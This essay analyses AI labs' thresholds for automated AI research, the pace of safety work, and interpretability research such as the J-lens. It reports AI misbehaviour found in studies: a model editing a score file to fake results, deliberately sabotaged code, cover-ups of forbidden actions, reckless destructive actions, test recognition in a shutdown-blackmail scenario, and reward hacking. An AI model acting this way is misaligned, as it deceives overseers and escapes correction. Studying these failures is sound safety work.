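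In July, with version 3.4, Anthropic settled another doubtful case, in which AI doubles people's speed but overall progress is no faster than before. This could happen if good ideas became harder to find, so that people working alone would progress at half the old pace. Under the April wording, this might have counted as a doubling, because Anthropic compared the actual pace with the pace it would expect without AI. It does not count under the July wording, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. In addition, it must now seem likely that a continuation of the trend would bring still greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it could.

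Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady trend might stay steady. That is a fair argument about speed, since a safety team facing steady progress has as much time as before. The argument is weaker on oversight, because AI accounts for half of the progress in the July example, and people may understand that half less well than the work they did themselves, whatever the overall pace. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both of the 2026 clarifications resolved the uncertainty by making the threshold harder to reach.

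### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either of two signs. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a period of several months in which a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

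OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold acceleration of AI research, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. OpenAI also has an earlier threshold, High, which doesn't depend on speed, but it doesn't require safeguards during development until the Critical level. This matters because automated AI research happens inside the company long before any release.

Google DeepMind also set separate critical levels for acceleration and automation. The first is for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The second is for AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. The word "substantially" leaves the company more room for judgement than a factor of two or five would.

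OpenAI is also working towards a capability that its own framework treats as a danger. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Depending on how capable that researcher is, it could reach the framework's Critical threshold.

### Comparing the promises with the thresholds

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years would be about a tenfold speed-up. Doing a decade of research in a year is also a tenfold speed-up, and doing it in a month is 120-fold.

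| Source | What gets faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Discoveries in biology and medicine | About 10 times |
| Altman, 2025, a decade in a year | Research, above all on AI | 10 times |
| Altman, 2025, a decade in a month | Research, above all on AI | 120 times |
| Anthropic's threshold | Growth in AI capabilities | 2 times |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | A new generation of AI models | 5 times |

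The rows measure different things, so they don't show that the leaders promise five or sixty times what Anthropic considers dangerous. Biology can speed up while AI progress continues at the same pace. AlphaFold, for example, helped biologists a great deal but did nothing to speed up its own development. Research can also speed up more than the capabilities it produces, as in Anthropic's example with the chips.

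Altman's promise is the easiest to compare with a threshold, because he was writing about AI research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms contribute equally to a normal year's progress. If algorithms advance by ten years in one while computing power advances by one, total progress is the average of the two, or 5.5 times the normal pace. That is more than either company's threshold. Ten times as much research may not produce ten times the improvement, since researchers need chips for their experiments and may use up the easy ideas first. But to reach Anthropic's doubling, algorithms would only have to improve three times as fast, which is less than a third of the tenfold improvement assumed here for Altman's more modest scenario.

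The powerful AI that Amodei described would cross the threshold for automated research regardless of how fast medicine advanced. The five to ten years in which he expects cures begin only once that AI exists, so Anthropic needs its safeguards for automated research ready when that period starts.

### Whether safety research can keep up

Faster AI research would also speed up work on safety, and the companies' plans rely on this. OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to automate alignment research, and Google DeepMind's researchers expect AI to eventually do most of the thinking on safety. The outcome depends on whether safety research or capabilities research speeds up more.

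A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose AI is *D* years away from some dangerous level of ability at the old pace. Capabilities then start to advance *k* times as fast, and safety research *a* times as fast. The dangerous level arrives after *D/k* years, during which safety researchers do what would have taken them *aD/k* years at their old pace. If *D* is 4, *k* is 4 and *a* is 2, the dangerous level arrives in one year, and by then the researchers have done two years' worth of work instead of the four they would have done without the speed-up.

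| Capabilities, *k* | Safety research, *a* | Calendar years left | Years' worth of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Only the ratio of *a* to *k* affects how much safety work gets done. In the last row, safety research goes four times as fast as before, which would look like a great success to the safety team, yet the team completes less than half of what it would have done if nothing had sped up. The plans work only if *a* keeps up with *k* or somebody reduces *k*.

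The model also implies that the more AI speeds up safety research, the more work each month of delay adds. With *a* at 2, one extra calendar year supplies the two missing years of work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment.

The model has at least two important limitations. Nobody knows whether four years' worth of work would be enough. The model also assumes that researchers could do any kind of safety work at any time. Amodei disagrees. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the AI models of that time could not deceive, manipulate or cheat to any significant degree, and he compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the most useful safety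 work becomes possible only when AI models are already fairly close to the dangerous level, and a high *k* shortens that period.

Safety research may lag because people still have to do part of it. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. If a quarter of the work takes as long as before, the whole job can go at most four times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If half the work takes as long as before, the job can go at most twice as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

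This limit also applies to capabilities research, but it probably slows safety research more, because automatic tests can replace fewer of the human judgements there. Anthropic expects that once AI research is automated, AI systems may do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, because the systems might have manipulated what the assessors see. That is the right precaution, but it takes time, particularly from safety research.

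Some safety work does scale with the number of AI systems, because other AI systems do it. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the platform that Anthropic's researchers and engineers use most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A slower system reads the records afterwards and passes about 100,000 of them a week to further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases a week. No human staff could read a billion decisions, so Anthropic had little alternative. But the arrangement depends on the monitors being reliable, and the low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if they catch most of what they should.

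Anthropic has also published how it divides its computing power. In one week of July 2026, safety work got about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for research that AI carried out. Anthropic's safety research therefore seems to rely on AI more than its other research does, which is mildly encouraging for *a*, though one week is a small sample. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* added that the company considers the figures conservative and computing power an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise. That is a good reason not to judge the company by the 6 per cent, but also to expect safety research to speed up less, because AI can't multiply human expertise the way it multiplies computation.

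### What anyone can measure so far

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress:

- At level 0, AI is not involved.
- At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
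- At level 4, AI "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At level 5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and introduces the solution with no human involvement.

Mint reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. The company drew its data from internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledged that this kind of measurement has no standard method and that using AI systems to judge work done by AI is risky.

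The growth is striking even if the ratings are rough, but the index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half of the original working time. The real figure could be higher, because AI also speeds up the work that people share with it, or lower, because people have to supervise and correct what it does. A company could also give a task to AI to save money without finishing it any sooner.

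Other kinds of evidence have weaknesses too. Staff can estimate how much AI speeds them up, but METR has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and raised this problem in response to Anthropic's February report. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, don't rely on opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described one that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But as Anthropic pointed out, only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

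The rate at which new models improve is closer to what the thresholds measure. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, used a score that combines many benchmarks and argued that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic seemed to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Three times the usual pace would meet Anthropic's threshold if it continued and if AI research had caused it. A single model can't establish either condition, since a company might also get a sudden jump by training a much larger model or by holding a release back. The analysis left open whether the jump was temporary, and Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of the pace.

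*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence was not enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It warned that people might not be able to detect an extreme acceleration in advance or rule one out.

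Anthropic partly answered that complaint in the autumn by giving METR an unusual degree of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a precise account of how a laboratory doubled its speed would help its rivals do the same, and publishing it could bring on the danger the assessment was meant to measure. But the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence. By METR's own account, that evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about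 it. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on that material.

### Amodei's footnote and his warning of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He gave this as his first reason for slowing the development of AI capabilities. Two years earlier, in the tenth footnote of "Machines of Loving Grace", he had written that powerful AI would probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine".

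The rest of the footnote makes the two statements easier to reconcile, though taken alone they look like a reversal. Amodei expected AI to go on getting smarter quickly, but he expected its effect on the world to remain limited, because cells would still grow at their own speed and hospitals would still have to run trials. He was explaining the pace of science outside AI, and he has hardly changed his mind about that. In the September essay he still expected AI to be able to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. His earliest scenario of 2024 implied the same dates, so he has not moved this forecast earlier, even if AI has begun to advance drastically faster.

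The footnote is a poor guide to danger, however, because the limits on medicine don't apply equally to harm. An attack on computer networks takes place in software, so it isn't slowed by living tissue as a new drug is. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. A smarter model could shorten that period considerably while barely shortening an Alzheimer's trial. Self-improvement may therefore bring the dangers forward by years and the promised benefits by much less.

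He could have drawn this distinction in 2024, when his company's policy already provided a basis for it. Days after he set self-improvement aside in a footnote, Anthropic adopted a threshold for it because rapid advances might outpace the company's ability to deal with the risks. The forecast and the policy were consistent, but someone who read only the essay would have learned very little about self-improvement, which he later put first among his reasons to slow down.

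Another footnote in the essay fits the warning better, because in it Amodei guessed that the pace he described was probably "close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". If ten years of progress in one year is near the limit, then by his own standard self-improvement that pushed the pace well beyond that would be unwelcome, even with a perfectly aligned AI. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

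## Amodei's 2025 deadline for interpretability research

Of the safety programmes described so far, only OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment project gave a date by which its research should succeed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei announced such a date for Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. He also gave a forecast for AI itself, and described a race between interpretability and AI progress.

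Amodei wrote that powerful AI could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. On these dates, the most capable systems ever built would be in use for at least three years (2027 to 2030) and at most nine (2026 to 2035) before anyone could reliably examine them. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

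The gap is a worst case because Amodei gave only the earliest dates when powerful AI might arrive. He also pointed out that an unfinished interpretability tool still finds some problems.

Anthropic's own goal was more ambitious than Amodei's bet on 2030 at the earliest. By 2027 it wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei did not explain how the two fit together. Perhaps the goal referred to ordinary models and the bet to much more advanced ones, but if powerful AI arrived in 2027, those would be the same models. The goal is probably best read as a stretch target, which Anthropic could miss without proving the longer forecast wrong.

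### Three ways to close the gap

Amodei first asked more people to join the field, including at rival companies, and warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought it too early to mandate the tests themselves, since nobody yet knew what a law should require. Finally, he proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He believed this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability before building truly powerful AI.

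The last proposal would use some of the democracies' lead for safety. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei wanted them to have a lead but did not say they should use any of it this way. Even a full two-year lead would not be enough on its own, because at least one year of the gap would remain by his own dates, so most of the help has to come from faster research.

He was also sceptical that companies would slow down, even within democracies. In a footnote he compared trying to slow them to stopping a freight train with a toe, and thought it barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He wrote that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The plan is therefore somewhat circular, because interpretability research would have to produce this evidence before companies slowed down to give it more time.

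### Features and circuits

Researchers can already test a model by talking to it, but Amodei compared this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is clearly unreliable. Interpretability researchers study the model's computation instead. They can read every number inside the model, but have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

In early image models, some artificial neurons had an obvious meaning. One detected cars, partly from the activity of wheel neurons below the body of the car. In language models, most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. Anthropic's explanation was superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Ten neurons can represent ten concepts at one neuron each, or 45 if each concept uses a different pair. The model can tell the pairs apart as long as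 few are active at once.

Researchers untangle the combinations by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few features at a time, drawn from a very large set. Many features match ideas that people recognise, such as music genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used another AI system to label them. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and 30 million would be about 3 per cent of that.

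Researchers can also turn a feature up or down to test whether its label correctly describes its effect. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a chain of features. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The model may write only "Austin", but a researcher can see the intermediate "Texas" step. By April 2025 Anthropic had traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected to find millions.

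### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

Amodei admitted that knowing every concept and circuit would still leave open how to use that knowledge. Anthropic had therefore run an experiment in which a "red team" gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively.

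The red team knows the answer and can check the diagnosis, an advantage over studying an ordinary model, where nobody knows the answer. But the result is modest evidence for the tools. Amodei gave no success rates, and the teams knew there was something to find. They could evidently use other methods too.

He wanted such tests to develop into a routine "brain scan" that would check models for deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. He expected these scans to be a key part of testing models at ASL-4, the safety level whose requirements Anthropic had left unfinished in 2024. Developers would avoid training on the results, because doing so could teach a model to pass the scan without fixing the underlying problems.

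### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for listing words that a model is disposed to say but may never write.

At each layer of its computation, a model holds a list of numbers, *h*, for every word or word fragment it reads. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in *h* would alter the numbers at the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. They averaged the answer over a thousand prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one context. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer (a Jacobian, in mathematics), and they call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

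lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Multiplying by *J* converts the numbers from the middle of the computation into the form they have at the end. The norm step rescales them. *W* is the model's own table for turning final numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the words with the highest probabilities.

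One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. This result is much better evidence than the lens reading alone, because it shows that the model was using the pattern.

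These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain broadcasts a small selection of its contents to many specialised systems. The more important finding for safety is that a good deal of the model's deliberate reasoning passes through these patterns, where researchers can read some of it.

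Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes several cases. In one, researchers had trained a model in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. Its output on ordinary requests looked unremarkable, but the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its response. No such words appeared for an unmodified model. In another case, from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

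A third case casts doubt on ordinary safety tests. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a contrived scenario in which it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. The model never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When researchers switched those patterns off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

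### An outside check

Anthropic showed the paper to several experts before publication and published their reviews in July as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The most useful review for judging reliability is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He accepted the central claim, called the paper fantastic and wanted to try the lens on Google's Gemini models.

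Nanda and two junior researchers also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. Several worked, at least weakly. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the researchers made mistakes or because of the model's limits. A test like the spider question gave an ambiguous result, because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step before it.

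He cautioned that, in the blackmail case, suppressing "fake" might only stop the model from writing that the scenario was fake, which would change what it wrote next. He still thought there was probably some real effect, because the model had not resorted to blackmail even when it had not written that the scenario might be fake. He was also wary of the models with planted flaws, because training a fault into a model tends to make it keep returning to the narrow subject of that training, and a fault that arose by accident might leave a fainter trace.

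Nanda expected the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and recommended it mainly for suggesting explanations that investigators then check by other means. In Anthropic's trials with an automated auditor, the lens did much worse on some faults than others. One fault it handled poorly was reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well), which Amodei had used as his example. Nanda suggested that single words may describe reward hacking poorly.

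One of the paper's ideas carries a further risk. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards it behaved more honestly in their tests, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. They did not train on the lens readings, so they did not break Amodei's rule about the hidden exam. But training that fills the workspace with reassuring words could make those words less informative. However, removing the new patterns undid most of the improvement, so the patterns apparently did affect the model's behaviour.

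### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware the actions were transgressive while it took them. Behaviour alone could hardly have shown this, since a model can delete the same files knowingly or by mistake. Google DeepMind's researchers count only knowing harm as misalignment, so the finding bears on whether these incidents meet their definition.

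The same card warned that Mythos 5 recognised tests at a significant rate and did not always mention it, and introduced new measurements of this awareness. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an independent review of an earlier model's card, had argued that Anthropic underestimated the problem in Opus 4.8. The review also objected that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. It found no evidence that Opus 4.8 was unsafe, but concluded that some verdicts were more confident than the methods warranted.

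Anthropic now uses interpretability on real models and publishes uncomfortable results, which is more than it could do in April 2025. However, Amodei compared the work to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again. The finding about Mythos 5 identifies a problem but does not show whether anyone can fix it.

### Nanda's case against relying on it

About ten days after Amodei's essay, Nanda gave a much less hopeful personal view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of judging whether a superintelligent system is safe, "with interpretability or otherwise". The methods are noisy, and a capable system might learn to hide its intentions from them.

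His claim and Anthropic's goal for 2027 can both be true, because detecting most problems in today's models is far easier than ruling out problems in a superintelligence. He disagrees with Amodei's longer-term forecast that interpretability will be reliable for very advanced AI by 2035 at the latest.

Nanda wanted interpretability research to continue, but objected to treating it as the only way to detect deception. He recommended a portfolio in which it supports other methods, such as setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. Two hypothetical methods that each miss a fifth of dangerous models would together miss only 4 per cent if their misses were unrelated, but nearly 20 per cent if the same skill at concealment defeated both. Interpretability is therefore most valuable where it fails for different reasons than behavioural tests do, and the blackmail case suggests that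 this sometimes happens.

One person who replied to Nanda doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince others that the model was deceptive. If this doubt is right, Amodei's hope that interpretability would supply the "smoking gun" is misplaced. The events of 2026 give the doubt some support, since OpenAI began rewriting its risk framework after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an act that was visible without examining a model's internals. Experiments like the swap from "spider" to "ant" might persuade more people than a list of suspicious words, because anyone can see the answer change.

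### From full understanding to practical tools

At the end of 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved away during the year from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a model's whole mechanism. The researchers would instead choose measurable tasks that stand in for real safety goals. They would start with the simplest method, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop something more elaborate only when that failed. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity had proved more effective than complex methods.

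Critics replied that this would filter out the most important discoveries. One reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, added that interpretability involves extra overhead, so comparing it with methods that lack this overhead will favour approaches that score well over those that explain the model.

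The J-lens partly supports both sides. Gurnee and colleagues started from a question in neuroscience, with no guarantee of a practical result, and produced a tool that Nanda's group found easy to reproduce with few resources. Nanda was only somewhat persuaded of its practical use and found the scientific discovery behind it far more interesting. But his team's new approach allowed research driven by curiosity as long as researchers later tested the results on a task, as Anthropic did when it tried the lens in audits.

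The most ambitious approach to interpretability has not clearly failed. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of an open model, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the units had one main function. Some OpenAI staff considered this historic, while many specialists thought it merely fine. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called it an important contribution that did not mean anyone would soon solve interpretability. If Cammarata is right, reading the parts of a model will be much easier than Amodei supposed, though predicting what the parts will do together is a separate problem.

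### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had also shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models. The team now focuses on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, above all catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

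One reason was that Claude models had taken part in real cyber incidents and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Another was that reading a model's written reasoning may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI had reported in September that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

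The shift brings the research closer to the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems and did not require full understanding. But it weakens Amodei's longer-term forecast, because he based it on the field's "current trajectory" in 2025 and two of the leading teams have since changed direction.

Anthropic probably won't meet the goal by the start of 2027. Nanda, a sympathetic reviewer, wrote in July 2026 that he would not be surprised if the J-lens failed to help in any given investigation, and that basically no existing interpretability technique was dependable enough for such a failure to surprise him. Such tools are still some way from reliably detecting most problems, as the goal requires. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has another twelve months, but results that take 18 months from December 2026 would not arrive until mid-2028.

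It may be hard to tell even then, because Amodei did not say which problems count, what share of them is "most", or how often a reliable method may be wrong. Nanda asked for more data on how often the lens raises false alarms. Blind audits could provide that data if the auditors examined sound models as well as flawed ones and published their misses and false alarms.

Detecting "most" problems would also leave a good deal of danger. If a model has ten unrelated problems and a scan has a 90 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all ten is about 35 per cent. That might be acceptable for a model that books flights, but even one missed problem could be dangerous in the system Amodei thought might exist by 2027.

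## Anthropic in early 2026: a warning essay and the end of the pause commitment

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of powerful AI. On 24 February, Anthropic rewrote its risk framework and gave up its pause commitment, which had been its own way of gaining time if interpretability or other safety research fell behind.

### The counterpart to "Machines of Loving Grace"

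Amodei took his title from a scene in the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He wrote that his 2024 essay had described a civilisation that had already grown up, and that he now wanted to describe the dangerous period before that.

He kept his definition of powerful AI and thought it might be one or two years away, with a very strong chance of it arriving within the next few years. He also thought that the current generation of AI might be able to build the next by itself in only one or two years. He therefore considered humanity "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", although he thought politicians had become less interested in the danger and more in the opportunity.

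To sort the risks, he imagined that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in about 2027 and did ten things in the time others took to do one. A national security adviser would have five worries:

- Autonomy. The newcomers might have goals of their own and take control.
- Misuse for destruction. People who could release a plague today are usually highly trained and have a lot to lose. A model that coached anyone through the work for weeks would give the same ability to people with less skill and more malice. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.
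- Misuse for seizing power. A government could use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and drone armies that need no obedient soldiers.
- Economic disruption. Amodei stood by his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
- Indirect effects. A century of progress in a decade could be destabilising in itself, for instance if attempts to make people more intelligent also made them more power-hungry.

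In the last item, Amodei listed the rapid progress he had predicted in 2024 as a danger that would remain even if people solved all the other problems.

He also listed AI companies among those who might seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He found this "somewhat awkward to say". AI companies have computing power, expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of people, whom they could manipulate through their products. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance could restrain them and suggested that they make public promises, such as never to stockpile military hardware.

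Quartz called the essay a "positioning statement" by a man who was helping to lead the race he warned about. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the careful company, but that doesn't make his warning wrong. A more specific weakness is that his ranking covers only the deliberate seizure of power. It leaves out the risk from AI systems with goals of their own, which would also come from AI companies, including Anthropic.

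### Neither doom nor dismissal

Amodei argued that AI can go wrong even though developers train it to follow instructions. He described an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training tasks but left it able to do so. After Claude cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei attributed this to the model taking on the character of a bad person. When the researchers instead told it to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer implied bad character, the other destructive behaviour went away. They used real training environments, which makes the result harder to dismiss as artificial.

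He also rejected the view that AI will inevitably seize power. In his account, pessimists argue that training on many tasks teaches a model that power helps with all of them, so it will seek power in the real world. He objected that this assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had found instead that models learn a range of humanlike characters from human writing, and that later training selects among them. He still considered misalignment a real risk, because some of a model's many strange behaviours could be persistent and destructive.

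Mowshowitz thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading the essay, but called this account of the pessimists a straw man. In his view, their argument doesn't require an AI to have a single goal, because power is as useful to an agent with a hundred goals as to an agent with one. An agent guided by virtues or rules could also conclude that it ought to have more power. He expected the humanlike complexity of today's models to fade as they improved, because he saw it as a way of coping with their limitations.

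A defender of Amodei can agree that power is useful for almost any goal but deny that every capable agent will seek it. A programming model could in theory improve its chances of finishing a task by taking over more computers. But if training has shaped it to think about code when someone asks for code, it may never act on that incentive. Many capable people could also gain from more power but don't pursue it.

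This defence succeeds against the claim that takeover is inevitable. It does not justify Amodei's description of the pessimists, because they have argued at length for what he called a hidden assumption. The defence also relies on evidence from models much weaker than the ones in dispute. One reader added that even if a careful company built a powerful system that did not seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did.

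The disagreement affects Amodei's first remedy, which is to train Claude on a "constitution", a document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants it to have. This could work for powerful AI if character persists as models become more capable, but if Mowshowitz is right, it would fail at about the point where people needed it most. Amodei's goal for 2026 was that Claude would almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. The attempted cover-ups that Anthropic was investigating by December were serious, even if a few incidents among billions of actions might still fit that goal.

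### Amodei's remedies and their limits

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Besides better training, Amodei wanted interpretability research, monitoring of models in use and public disclosure of problems. He proposed guarding against biological weapons by filtering what models write and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. In one test, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Amodei called a ban on selling advanced chips to China perhaps the most important single measure, and he supported progressive taxes to spread the wealth from AI.

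He did not think companies could do all this voluntarily. On some models, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons accounted for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running the model, so a rival could save money by dropping its own. He concluded that legislation was the only solution to careless companies. But he mostly asked for laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and wanted to hold off on stricter rules until there was stronger evidence of danger.

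Clear evidence may come too late, and a government that waits for it could fall further behind with each new model. A month after the essay, Anthropic reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

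Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. He thought only "a slight moderation" was possible, in which democracies would use part of their lead to proceed more carefully, much as he had proposed in 2025. Anthropic's policy still contained a promise to stop under certain conditions. In a footnote to his essay, he complained that the company had repeatedly found its voluntary rules too rigid.

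### What Anthropic gave up and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the 2024 promise, which required a pause in training only if security was not in place. Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable.

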